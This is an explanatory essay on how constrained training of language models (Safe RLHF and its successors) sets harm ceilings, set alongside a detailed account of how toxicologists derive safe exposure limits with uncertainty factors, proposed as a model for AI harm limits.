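# Setting numerical limits on harm from AI systems under deep uncertainty

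## How constrained training uses a harm limit it does not choose

A harm limit for an AI system is the highest rate of harm that people will accept from it in real use. It must specify a kind of harm and a unit of use, such as dangerously wrong medical advice per million conversations. Some training methods already use roughly this sort of limit. They make a system as useful as possible while keeping a measure of harm below a fixed number that someone sets before training starts. The mathematics works equally well with a lax number or a strict one, so any justification for the number has to come from outside the method.

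A numerical limit on harm is hard to defend, partly because nobody has good probability estimates for many of the harms that matter most. Before considering how to defend a limit, it helps to look at how constrained training methods use the one they are given.

### Maximising reward under a ceiling

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained training adds a second score, the cost, and puts a ceiling on its average:

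maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the reward, C is the cost, E[ ] is the average over the situations in training, and d is the ceiling. The designer states the ceiling in the second half of that line, and the training procedure finds what multiple of the cost to subtract from the reward. Without that ceiling, a designer who wanted less harm would have to guess the multiple.

The harm limit, L, applies to real use, where people ask odd questions and attackers try things that no tester thought of. A system that only just meets L in the laboratory will probably exceed it in real use, so the test ceiling d has to be stricter than L by some safety margin. Defending d therefore requires a defensible L and a reason for the size of the margin.

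Researchers used constrained training on simulated robots before they used it on chatbots. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed it as the main formalism for "safe exploration", which means learning by trial and error without dangerous errors. OpenAI released the *Safety Gym* tasks with the paper so that researchers could compare how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while learning. In a simulator, the cost is often easy to define. *CRAX* (2026), for example, records a cost when a robot hits a solid obstacle, breaks a speed limit or leaves the permitted area, so a ceiling on the cost limits the number of such events. Language models have no built-in counter of this kind, so someone has to build one.

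### Safe RLHF, step by step

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a constrained training method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Ordinary RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness into a single score, but the two conflict, since a model that refuses every question is harmless but unhelpful.

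Safe RLHF starts by collecting separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers marked a question and its answer as safe only if the pair posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Separating the questions also made the workers more consistent. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and about 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one combined preference.

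Next, the team used those labels to train a reward model that predicts helpfulness and a cost model that predicts harm. The cost model learned from the rankings to give the more harmful of two answers a higher score. It learned from the safe-or-unsafe labels to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so zero is the boundary between the two.

The last step is the constrained training itself. The procedure maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a penalty weight that moves during training. With d as the ceiling, the rule for updating it is

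ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − d)

and α sets the speed. While the average cost is above d, the bracket is positive, λ rises, and harm counts for more in the next round of learning. Once the model gets under the ceiling, λ falls and helpfulness takes over again. (An economist would read λ as a price on harm.) Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the middling ones did worse than the moving weight.

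The team used this method to train Alpaca-7B, a small open model, over three rounds. The share of its answers to the evaluation prompts that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The ceiling was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The team lists these ceilings in a table of training settings, alongside the starting value of λ.

### What an average hides

Dai and colleagues first required the cost to be at or below zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they replaced it with a weaker constraint on the average cost and added d, a setting meant to control the probability of harmful answers.

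A limit on average cost only loosely controls the probability of an unsafe answer. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts, where one answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a ceiling of zero even though half of its answers are unsafe. They use the term "safety compensation" for very safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in this way. It also happens outside toy examples. They took a model whose average cost was already below the ceiling, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and found that more training under the average constraint made it no safer because it already met the constraint.

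Results from Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, support the same conclusion. The model they judged best met a ceiling of zero with an average harm score of −0.58, but the scores had a spread of 16.70. If they fall about evenly on either side of the average, close to half the answers were on the harmful side of zero.

The average also doesn't show how harm is distributed by size. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. A thousand answers with a cost of 1 and one answer with a cost of 1,000 add up to the same total. This is probably the most serious of the complaints for anyone setting a limit on injuries, since few people consider a thousand bruises equivalent to one death.

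Peng and colleagues replace the cost C with max(C, 0), so that an extremely safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. They concede that finding a model that is safe on every answer is very hard and perhaps impossible. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) deliberately keep the constraint on the average, because they expect a constraint on each answer to make training brittle.

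The other repair compares whole distributions. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) requires the trained model's median answer to have a lower cost than the starting model's median answer, its worst hundredth to have a lower cost than the old worst hundredth, and so on across the distribution. A weighting function sets which part of the distribution counts most, so the developers of a medical assistant could put nearly all the weight on the worst answers. Of the seven weightings tested, five gave a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF's 93%, with the best reaching 97%, and two gave a smaller share. The cost model that guided the training also judged the answers, which makes every method in the comparison look better. The weighting function gives developers more control, but somebody has to choose the weighting too.

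### Where the number comes from

In robotics benchmarks, the harm limit is mostly a difficulty setting. *CRAX* makes it adjustable so that researchers can make a task harder or easier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that researchers typically fit the limit to each task, so that it is neither too loose nor too tight to tell algorithms apart. The paper also tests a uniform limit of 20 on six tasks. On two of them, every method's reward fell to almost nothing, which made the comparison uninformative. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for every competing algorithm in its experiments, "to target almost-sure safety".

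Raising the harm limit when a task is hard is reasonable for a benchmark, which ranks algorithms and so needs a limit that some of them meet and others fail. It becomes a problem in systems that people use, because the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to how much harm is acceptable.

Papers on language models are often just as brief about the limit. Liu and colleagues call it a "predefined threshold" and set it to zero, and Pandit and colleagues write of a "predefined safety threshold". Peng and colleagues assume a limit of zero "w.l.o.g." (without loss of generality). This is algebraically correct, because E[C] ≤ d and E[C − d] ≤ 0 are the same condition, but the choice of limit then becomes the choice of where to put zero on the cost scale. In Safe RLHF, the crowdworkers' labels determine that zero, so whoever wrote the 14 categories and the labelling instructions did much to set the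 limit, presumably without thinking of it that way.

The two newest methods base their ceilings on the starting model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* requires an improvement of 10 points over that model, whose average cost was about zero, so Safe RLHF, the comparison method, was given a ceiling of −10. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and use the constraint to choose among several candidate answers. They set the ceiling at −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model. They explain that the Llama model already had a low average cost, so a stricter ceiling suited it, while the Qwen model needed a more permissive one.

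To show that their choice of ceiling was "principled rather than arbitrary", the researchers tried a range of ceilings on the Llama model. Ceilings of −2 and −3 had no effect because the model already scored about −3.5, and the method could not meet a ceiling of −5. It met every ceiling they tried between those bounds. This is good evidence that the method can enforce a given ceiling within that range, and −4 is a sensible value for demonstrating it because it is near the middle. But the results are not evidence that a score of −4 is an acceptable amount of harm. Choosing ceilings this way also gives the more harmful model a looser ceiling, which would be an odd rule for a regulator to adopt.

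### A second number to choose

Safe RLHF aims at its ceiling and may miss. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a guarantee. Their procedure has to satisfy

Pr(E[C] ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the largest acceptable chance that the procedure hands over a model whose true average cost is above d. They split the data in two. On the first part they train a model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation has to stay under the ceiling. On the second part, which the model has never seen, they calculate an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is under the ceiling, the procedure returns the model. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

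In 30 trials with d at 0 and δ at 0.1, no unsafe model got through. In a second experiment, the researchers tightened the ceiling in steps from 0 to −12, with one training run at each of the five ceilings. The new method met all five, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. The researchers acknowledge that one run per ceiling is thin evidence.

The user must now justify both the harm limit and δ. A δ of 0.1 allows a one-in-ten chance of releasing a model that breaks the limit. That may be acceptable for rude language but would be extraordinarily high for advice on drug doses. The theorem holds for any δ between 0 and 1, so it does not settle which value to use. The guarantee is also narrower than the word "safe" suggests, because it covers only the average cost score, and safety compensation can still occur. It also assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as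 those in training. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, and that prompts which were rare in training may become common.

### Why a cost score is not a count of injuries

The cost is a model's prediction of how crowdworkers would judge a piece of text. The discussion so far has treated it as a measure of harm, but it can differ from the actual harm to people for several reasons.

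The cost model's prediction of harm can be wrong. In the final round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe about 86% of the time. Pandit and colleagues found that it scored as unsafe an answer telling a novelist that a character cannot realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. It also scored a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". Of a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts, the cost model rated only 94 as safe, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival cost model and wrote the labelling rules for it, so the size of the gap deserves some suspicion, though the individual examples are harder to dismiss.

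Sometimes the scale has no fixed zero either, so a score of zero doesn't mark any particular boundary. The 2025 high-confidence method and the 2026 method with the ceilings of −4 and 0.8 both drop the safe-or-unsafe labels and train their cost models on comparisons alone. Training on comparisons uses only the difference between two scores. If 5 were added to every score, the cost model would fit its data equally well, but a ceiling of zero would set a quite different limit.

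Even a perfect prediction of the crowdworkers' judgments would not measure injuries, because the crowdworkers judged text. Most people who read a harmful answer do nothing with it, and some answers that look harmless to a rater will hurt a reader in circumstances the rater could not see. Translating an average score of −3 into injuries per million conversations would require records of what happened to people afterwards, which the labels and rankings do not contain.

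### Per million of what?

A harm rate also needs a unit, because the same rate can look small in one unit and large in another. For a system that has a billion conversations a day, one harm per million conversations comes to 1,000 harms a day, or 365,000 a year. For a person who has one conversation a day with that system, it means about a 1 in 2,700 chance of harm in a year.

Whether the limit counts harm per answer or per conversation also matters. If a typical conversation contains ten answers, one harm per million answers is about ten harms per million conversations, or about 10,000 harms a day at a billion conversations a day. A long conversation can also do damage that no single answer in it would do alone. Safe RLHF scores single answers, and Dai and colleagues list its restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation.

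The 2.45% from Safe RLHF is the share of harmful answers to a particular set of evaluation prompts. The set included questions written for the 14 harm categories and attacks from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers. If the figure appears without that unit, readers could mistake it for a rate in ordinary use, which would mean 24,500 harmful answers per million. The figure does not measure how often ordinary users ask such things.

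### Deep uncertainty, and two kinds of threshold

A developer can estimate how often a chatbot misstates a drug dose by sampling conversations and counting the errors, although rare errors require very large samples. Counting cannot answer other questions, such as how likely a model is to help somebody start an epidemic. Experts can disagree about who would try, which steps would stop them, and how much a model's help would add. This is deep uncertainty, a situation in which experts cannot agree on how to model the problem or what probabilities to assign.

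Constrained training does not naturally accommodate deep uncertainty, because the expectation E[ ] is taken over one list of situations with one set of weights. A 2026 method from Chittepu and colleagues, which picks among candidate answers, allows for some mismatch between its calibration prompts and real ones. They redraw the calibration prompts 10,000 times and use a penalty weight near the top of the resulting range, which they present as a practical heuristic without a proof. Redrawing shows how much the penalty weight depends on which prompts were sampled, but it cannot add kinds of prompts that the sample never contained.

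Uncertainty this deep is one reason to use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, for instance to a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen, that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. Testers can check for that ability by giving the model tasks, without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. But choosing which level of ability should trigger safeguards still requires a judgement about risk. The harm limit L is a risk threshold because it sets a rate, which gives the probability, for a stated kind of harm, which gives the severity. The d in the training papers is a ceiling on a score, so it is neither a risk threshold nor a capability threshold.

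There are four main views on where L should come from. The first is that some levels of risk are unacceptable whatever the benefits, so the limit should be an absolute number like those regulators use for nuclear power and aircraft. The second is that an AI system should be no riskier than the human professionals or existing technology that people already live with. The third is that the limit should be set where the harm that a stricter limit would prevent balances the benefits it would give up. The fourth is that any such number is false precision under deep uncertainty, and that developers and regulators should do without one. Which view looks best depends a good deal on whether anyone can measure low harm rates, who has the right to choose for the people at risk, and who bears the consequences if the choice turns out badly.

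## How toxicologists set a safe exposure limit

Toxicologists set limits on chemicals from incomplete evidence because they may not deliberately poison people to find out what harms them. They feed a chemical to animals, find a dose that does no visible harm, and divide that dose by a number large enough to allow for what they could not learn from the experiment. The result is an amount that people can supposedly take in safely every day for life. The division creates a safety margin similar to the gap between d and L in constrained training, except that toxicologists give a reason for each part of their margin.

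### From a dose in rats to a limit for people

The dose at the start of the calculation is the point of departure. In the traditional method it is the "no-observed-adverse-effect level", or no-harm dose for short, which is the highest tested dose at which the animals showed no significant harm. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a background paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives a formula that amounts to this:

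safe daily dose = no-harm dose ÷ combined uncertainty factor

Toxicologists get the combined factor by multiplying separate ones, each usually 10, for whichever of five gaps in knowledge apply:

- People may be more sensitive than the test animals.
- Some people are more sensitive than others.
- The study may have been too short to show what a lifetime of exposure does.
- Every dose in the study may have caused harm, so that the calculation has to start from the lowest harmful dose.
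- Important studies may be missing, such as tests on developing young.

Suppose rats eat a chemical for two years at 10, 50 or 250 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, and only the top dose damages their livers. The no-harm dose is 50 mg per kilogram a day. Dividing by 10 for the step from rats to people and by 10 again for differences among people gives a limit of 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 mg per kilogram a day, or 35 mg a day for someone who weighs 70 kg. If the study had lasted only three months, dividing by another 10 would lower the limit to 0.05 mg per kilogram a day.

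When the evidence closes about half of a gap, EPA uses an uncertainty factor of 3 instead of 10. The 3 is the square root of 10, rounded, so two of these factors multiply to 10 rather than 9.

EPA calls the resulting limit a reference dose, and the World Health Organization (WHO) calls it an acceptable daily intake. Both are approximate. EPA describes its limit as a "soft" estimate that could be off by a factor of ten, so a person slightly above it will not necessarily fall ill, and staying below it does not guarantee safety. The agency adopted the term "uncertainty factor" partly because the older term, "safety factor", suggested that there was no risk below the limit.

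### Where the hundred came from

Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a 100-fold margin in 1954. The EPA calls the original choice "rather arbitrary". *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp, 2013) agrees and traces the margin's later history. Lehman and Fitzhugh meant it to cover differences between species, differences among people, and the chance that chemicals in food make one another more harmful. In 1957 an international committee on food additives accepted it "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary", and said it also covered sick people and the difficulty of estimating how much people eat.

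By the early 1980s toxicologists still used a safety factor of 100, but their explanation of it covered fewer things than before. They described it as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences among people, which left no allowance for mixtures. In 1981 an international meeting on pesticide residues decided that mixtures required no change in the method, because the possible combinations were unlimited and there was little data.

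The toxicologist Andrew Renwick later split each factor of 10 into two smaller factors, one for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react to it. For the step from animals to people, he chose 4 and 2.5. He admitted that his limited data would support a factor of 10 for absorption and clearance alone, but he chose factors that multiplied to the usual 10 and remarked that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

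### The evidence for each ten

A guessed number can turn out to be about right, so later evidence matters more than how the number was first chosen. Much of the difference in sensitivity between animals and people comes from body size. Small animals use more energy per kilogram and tend to clear chemicals faster, so they need a larger dose per kilogram for the same effect. Scaling doses by energy use gives a factor of about 7 for mice, 4 for rats and 1.4 for dogs.

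These factors are roughly right on average, but individual chemicals vary widely. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 63 cancer drugs in which the toxic dose in mice was typically 8 times the highest dose that patients tolerated, and more than 51 times for one drug in twenty. The corresponding figures for dogs were 1.2 and 7. A factor of 10 therefore looks more than large enough for dogs but too small for many chemicals tested only in mice. Cancer drugs are imperfect evidence, since doctors inject them for short periods into people who are already very ill. The European Chemicals Agency now multiplies the body-size factor by 2.5, giving 10 for a rat, 17.5 for a mouse and 3.5 for a dog.

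The early evidence on how much people differ in sensitivity came from rats. In 1983, Dourson and Stara used 490 lethality experiments to estimate how far sensitive animals differ from typical ones, and found that a factor of 10 was too small for 8% of the chemicals. Later researchers had human data, mostly on medicines. Renwick and Lazarus estimated in 1998 that a factor of 10 would leave 162 healthy adults in a million unprotected. Hattis and colleagues estimated that at a tenth of the dose that affects 5% of people, nearly 8 people in 100,000 would still respond to a typical chemical. For one chemical in twenty, 2 in 1,000 or more would respond.

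Whether those figures are good or bad depends on the target, which regulators have never formally set. Official definitions refer to a dose without "appreciable risk" but don't quantify that risk. Hattis and colleagues proposed a target of 95% confidence that fewer than 1 person in 100,000 suffers even a minimal adverse effect. Martin and colleagues treat that as roughly the accepted standard, and by that standard the usual factor of 10 is too small even for healthy adults.

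The remaining factors depend more on judgement. Agencies use default factors from 2 to 10 to extrapolate from a three-month study to a lifetime of exposure, and factors from 1 to 10 when a study has not identified a dose that causes no harm. Good human data can replace a default. For nitrate, nitrite and fluoride, EPA knew which infants or children were most vulnerable, so it reduced the factor for human differences to 1. But such data are rare. EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) reports that only 13 of 346 oral limits used a reduced factor for human differences.

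### A better starting dose

An error in the starting dose causes a proportional error in the limit. If none of 50 animals falls ill at a given dose, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate of illness is still nearly 6%. With 10 animals, it is 26%. A small study is therefore more likely to miss an effect and report a high no-harm dose, so the company that ran it benefits from a looser limit. The limit also depends on which doses are tested. If the team in the rat example had also tested 200 mg and seen no damage, the limit for the same chemical would have been 2 mg per kilogram instead of 0.5.

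The benchmark dose largely fixes both problems. Toxicologists first choose a small but measurable effect, such as a 5% fall in body weight or illness in an extra 10% of animals. They fit a curve to the results from every dose tested and find the dose at which the curve reaches that effect. The point of departure is the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose. A larger study narrows the interval and so tends to raise its lower end, which gives companies a reason to run better experiments.

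Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, give an example of a chemical that made rats lose weight. The dose that caused a 5% loss was between 5.6 and 11 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, with 90% confidence. The lower end of that range, 5.6, is the point of departure, and dividing it by 100 gives a limit of 0.056 mg per kilogram a day.

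The benchmark dose method starts from a dose known to harm some animals. EPA's review panel discussed whether a starting dose that makes 10% of them ill needs an extra safety factor, and could not agree. The no-harm dose may cause just as much undetected illness, so this is hardly a reason to go back to it.

### What multiplying the factors does

Multiplying three factors of ten assumes that the worst case holds for all three at once. A factor of 1,000 is needed only if people are ten times as sensitive as the rats, sensitive people are ten times as sensitive as typical people, and a lifetime of exposure is ten times as harmful as three months.

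Each gap can be modeled as an error that multiplies the true safe dose up or down. We assume the error has a median of 1, so it is as likely to make the limit too strict as too loose, and that a factor of 10 is large enough in 95% of cases. We also assume it is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the error then has a mean of 0 and a 95th percentile of 1. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation is 1 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.61.

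Multiplying errors means adding their logarithms. When k errors are independent their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.61 × √k and its 95th percentile is √k. The combined factor that covers 95% of cases is therefore

10^√k

For two independent tenfold errors, the combined factor is 26, whereas multiplying them gives 100. Multiplying is exactly right if the errors are perfectly correlated, because they are then all large together. For k errors with a correlation ρ between each pair of logarithms, the exponent of 10 becomes √(k + k(k − 1)ρ).

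| Number of errors | Factor needed if independent | Factor needed if correlation is 0.5 | Straight multiplication (perfect correlation) | Cases that straight multiplication covers if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 54 | 100 | 99% |
| 3 | 54 | 280 | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,450 | 10,000 | 99.95% |

If the errors are independent, limits are more protective for chemicals we know less about. The limit is too loose one time in 100 for a chemical with two gaps in its data, and one time in 2,000 for a chemical with four. This difference is a by-product of multiplying, and nobody chose it.

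The errors are probably not independent, though. Rats clear chemicals broken down by the liver enzyme CYP1A2 about six times as fast as people do, and mice about ten times as fast. The usual allowance for differences in clearance among people also fails to protect newborns from these chemicals. The same enzyme therefore contributes to the error in extrapolating from rats to adults and from adults to newborns. Estimating such correlations for a new chemical is difficult. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a quick way to combine lognormal uncertainties by hand but notes that dependencies between them "are not straightforward to address".

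EPA caps the combined factor. Multiplying five factors of 10 would give 100,000, which EPA's panel called inappropriate because the factors overlap. A missing study of young animals, for example, could count both as missing data and as doubt about sensitive people. The panel recommended a maximum of 3,000, down from 10,000 for oral doses. It also advised against setting any exposure limit that needs the full factor of 10 in four or more areas, because the data are then probably too poor to support one. The cap therefore also marks the point where the agency should stop calculating and ask for more studies.

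### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

Some critics think that multiplying several uncertainty factors together produces limits far below any harmful dose. One example is the US limit of 0.7 picograms per kilogram of body weight a day for dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning and some chemical manufacturing. *Application of qualitative and quantitative uncertainty assessment tools* (2019) compares this limit with eight probability distributions for what it should be. In each distribution, at least 99.5% of the plausible values are higher than the limit. An unnecessarily strict limit can impose large clean-up costs for little health benefit.

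EPA also reports that some of its scientists thought the traditional factors were adequate because exposed populations had not shown widespread illness. This is weak evidence because, although widespread poisoning would probably attract attention, a small rise in a common disease could go unnoticed for decades.

Michael Dourson gives a more careful defence of uncertainty factors in *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells*, a published debate (Dourson, Ewart and colleagues, 2021). He argues that the factors are imprecise but not arbitrary, because the biology is imprecise too. In response to the complaint that people can differ in sensitivity by a hundredfold or more, he says that the calculation starts near the sensitive end of the range, not with the most resistant person, so a further factor of ten covers a much larger total spread.

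This answer works well when the people or animals in the study include sensitive ones, but less well for groups that differ from anyone in the study. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that protecting 99% of people with a slow form of one common liver enzyme would take a factor of 52 for clearance alone. They also report that, in data on 44 drugs, the usual allowance for clearance was too small in 70% of cases for premature babies in their first week and in 27% for babies between one week and two months old. It was never too small for children from two months to 18 years old. In 1996, the US Congress required an extra tenfold margin for infants and children in pesticide limits, though regulators may use a different margin if reliable data show that it is safe. The drug data suggest that newborns need the extra margin much more than schoolchildren do.

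Mixtures are a bigger gap, because people take in many chemicals at once but regulators mostly set limits for one at a time. If ten chemicals act on the body in the same way, a person who takes in each at its own limit gets the equivalent of ten times the limit for one. Harms from chemicals that act independently can also add up. If each of 100 chemicals harms 1 person in 10,000, together they harm about 1 in 100. Martin and colleagues want regulators to consider an additional factor for mixtures until they have better data on people's exposure.

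Under the simple model, a factor of 100 is more than enough to cover two errors. The criticisms differ because they use different inputs. Martin and colleagues tabulate an analysis by Gaylor and Kodell that closely resembles the model, with a median of 1 for both errors. Each error alone would need a factor of about 15 for 95% coverage, and the two together would need 46. But that analysis uses data from aquatic species and rats. When Martin and colleagues recalculated the result with data on human patients and volunteers, the median was well above 1. A typical chemical tested in rats already needed a factor of about 15, mostly because of body size and differences among people. They found that 100 would be too small for 15–20% of chemicals tested in rats. Across all the analyses they reviewed, the share ranged from under 5% to nearly 40%. These figures contradict the claim that 100 is a worst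 case, although they also indicate that it is adequate for most chemicals.

No factor helps if the test animals never show the harm. Maertens, Golden and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, examined repeat tests of the same chemicals under six standard guidelines and found that a test missed a toxic property about one time in three. Results from different laboratory species matched only about 60% of the time. Most of the team works at a centre that promotes alternatives to animal testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures come from several thousand repeated tests. Dourson and Ewart both accept that testing on human cells grown in the laboratory could remove the need for the animal-to-human factor. Such tests would introduce other unknowns, such as how a concentration in a dish relates to a dose in a person.

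### Stating how many people, and how surely

The traditional calculation produces a dose but does not estimate how many people that dose would harm. If a town's water is at twice the limit, for example, the method cannot estimate how many people would benefit from cleaning it up. In slides arguing for a replacement, Weihsueh Chiu wrote that most chemical "risk assessments" are actually "safety assessments" (Chiu 2020).

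Chiu and Slob developed their alternative alongside a project of the WHO's chemical safety programme. It requires three choices at the outset: the size of effect that matters, the share of people who may suffer it, and the confidence that the true share is no larger. The calculation then replaces each fixed factor with a probability distribution:

limit = animal dose × body-size adjustment × human variability ÷ (species uncertainty × other uncertainty)

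The human variability term is a fraction that converts the dose that affects a typical person into the dose that affects a sensitive one. For the most sensitive 1% it is e^(−2.33σ), where σ measures how widely people differ on a logarithmic scale. At the middle estimate of σ, 0.746, these people respond to about 18% or less of the dose that affects a typical person. Nobody knows σ exactly for a new chemical, so toxicologists give it a distribution too. A computer draws a random value for each term, multiplies the values, and repeats this ten million times.

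The animal dose for the rats that lost weight was uncertain by a factor of 2. Extrapolating to a typical person gave an interval of 0.53 to 5.5 mg per kilogram a day, a factor of 10. Extrapolating to the most sensitive 1% of people gave 0.031 to 1.4, a factor of 45. Chiu and Slob suggest setting the limit at the lower end of this last interval. A regulator could then claim 95% confidence that, at 0.031 mg per kilogram a day, no more than 1% of people would lose 5% or more of their body weight. The traditional method gave a limit of 0.056 for the same data, so it was slightly less cautious in this case.

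*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data in the derivation of an oral reference dose for HFPO-DA* (2026) supports the same conclusion in a more recent case, an industrial chemical better known as GenX. The traditional method gave a limit of 0.001 mg per kilogram a day, and the probabilistic method gave 0.0005. The probabilistic method used a WHO spreadsheet that let the factor for human differences vary from about 2 to 42, while the traditional method fixes it at 10. A twofold gap is small by the standards of toxicology, but it depends on the target of 1% of people, and a stricter target would have widened it.

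A limit that allows 1% of people to suffer an effect would allow a million cases among 100 million people who drink the same contaminated water. Chiu and Slob can calculate doses that would affect a smaller share of people, but the uncertainty grows quickly as that share shrinks. For a set of mouse tumour data, on the assumption that each person has a fixed threshold, the dose that would give 5% of people a tumour was uncertain by a factor of 23, and the dose for 0.01% by a factor of about 190. Even the wider interval depends on the assumption that sensitivity follows a lognormal curve far beyond the people anyone has studied, which would be wrong if a small group had an unusual gene that affected their sensitivity.

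US regulators have been slow to adopt probabilistic methods. The National Academies recommended a quantitative treatment of uncertainty in 1994, probabilistic methods in 2009 and systematic uncertainty analysis in 2014. Some EPA scientists have tried a probabilistic approach on acrolein, an irritant found in smoke, but the agency had yet to write one into its rules as of April 2026, according to the GenX paper. The calculations are no longer the obstacle, since *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* (2025) draws on probabilistic limits for thousands of substances.

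Regulators elsewhere also still mostly divide by round numbers. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* (2026) reviews 46 assessments by Japan's food safety commission. The combined factor was 1,000 in 21 of them, the classic 100 in only eight, and 3,000, the highest used, in three.

### Substances with no safe dose

Dividing a dose by 100 makes people safe only if the chemical has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. For many poisons this is plausible, because the body repairs minor damage and an organ can lose some cells without failing. But EPA assumes that a few molecular events in a single cell may be enough to start a tumour, so any dose of a carcinogen adds some probability of cancer. It applies this assumption mainly to chemicals that damage DNA and to those whose mechanism nobody has established. A carcinogen shown to work in another way can have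 a threshold, and regulators can then give it an ordinary limit.

Where there is no threshold, regulators choose a tolerable lifetime risk and calculate the corresponding dose. The usual US calculation starts from a dose that gives tumours to 10% of animals, adjusts it for body size, and draws a straight line down to zero. In Chiu and Slob's tumour data, a 1% risk on this line corresponds to 0.022 mg per kilogram a day, and a 0.01% risk to 0.00022 mg. Continuing down the line to a risk of one in a million gives 0.0000022 mg, a figure that no experiment on 50 mice per dose can check.

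This example only partly supports the straight line's reputation for caution. When Chiu and Slob treated each tumour as a matter of chance, the lower end of their interval for the dose carrying a 0.01% risk was 0.00018, slightly stricter than the line's 0.00022.

European food regulators divide the benchmark dose by the amount that people actually eat and check whether the result, the margin of exposure, is above 10,000. *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food* (2023) applies this test to a family of carcinogens, for average and high consumers. If the benchmark dose causes tumours in 10% of animals and risk falls in proportion to dose, a margin of 10,000 means a risk of 1 in 100,000. The European test therefore also has a tolerated risk built into it, although regulators don't state it.

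The division between poisons with a threshold and carcinogens without one may be wrong. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (2023) argues that even if each person has a threshold, thresholds differ, and in a large population some people's thresholds may be close to the dose everyone already gets. A small additional dose would then push a few more people over their thresholds. The paper recommends assuming that low doses carry some risk unless data show a threshold for the whole population, and replacing reference doses with doses tied to a stated risk.

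In 2009, the National Academies proposed that the EPA estimate low-dose risks for all kinds of harm, using a straight line for some chemicals and a curve for others. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* (2009) points out that choosing between the two requires knowing how a chemical acts, how people vary in their response, and what else they are already exposed to. Toxicologists know little of this for most chemicals, and the choice can change the estimated low-dose risk by several orders of magnitude.

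## Applying uncertainty factors to AI harm rates

AI developers cannot ethically expose children or people in crisis to a faulty chatbot to count how many are harmed, so they test it in other ways and judge how far the results apply to real use. Toxicologists face a similar problem and make this judgement with uncertainty factors. The same arithmetic could turn a harm limit for an AI system into a stricter limit for its tests. No developer, regulator or researcher appears to have published an AI limit derived this way, so the method can be judged only on its logic and on a small amount of data about how well tests predict behaviour in use.

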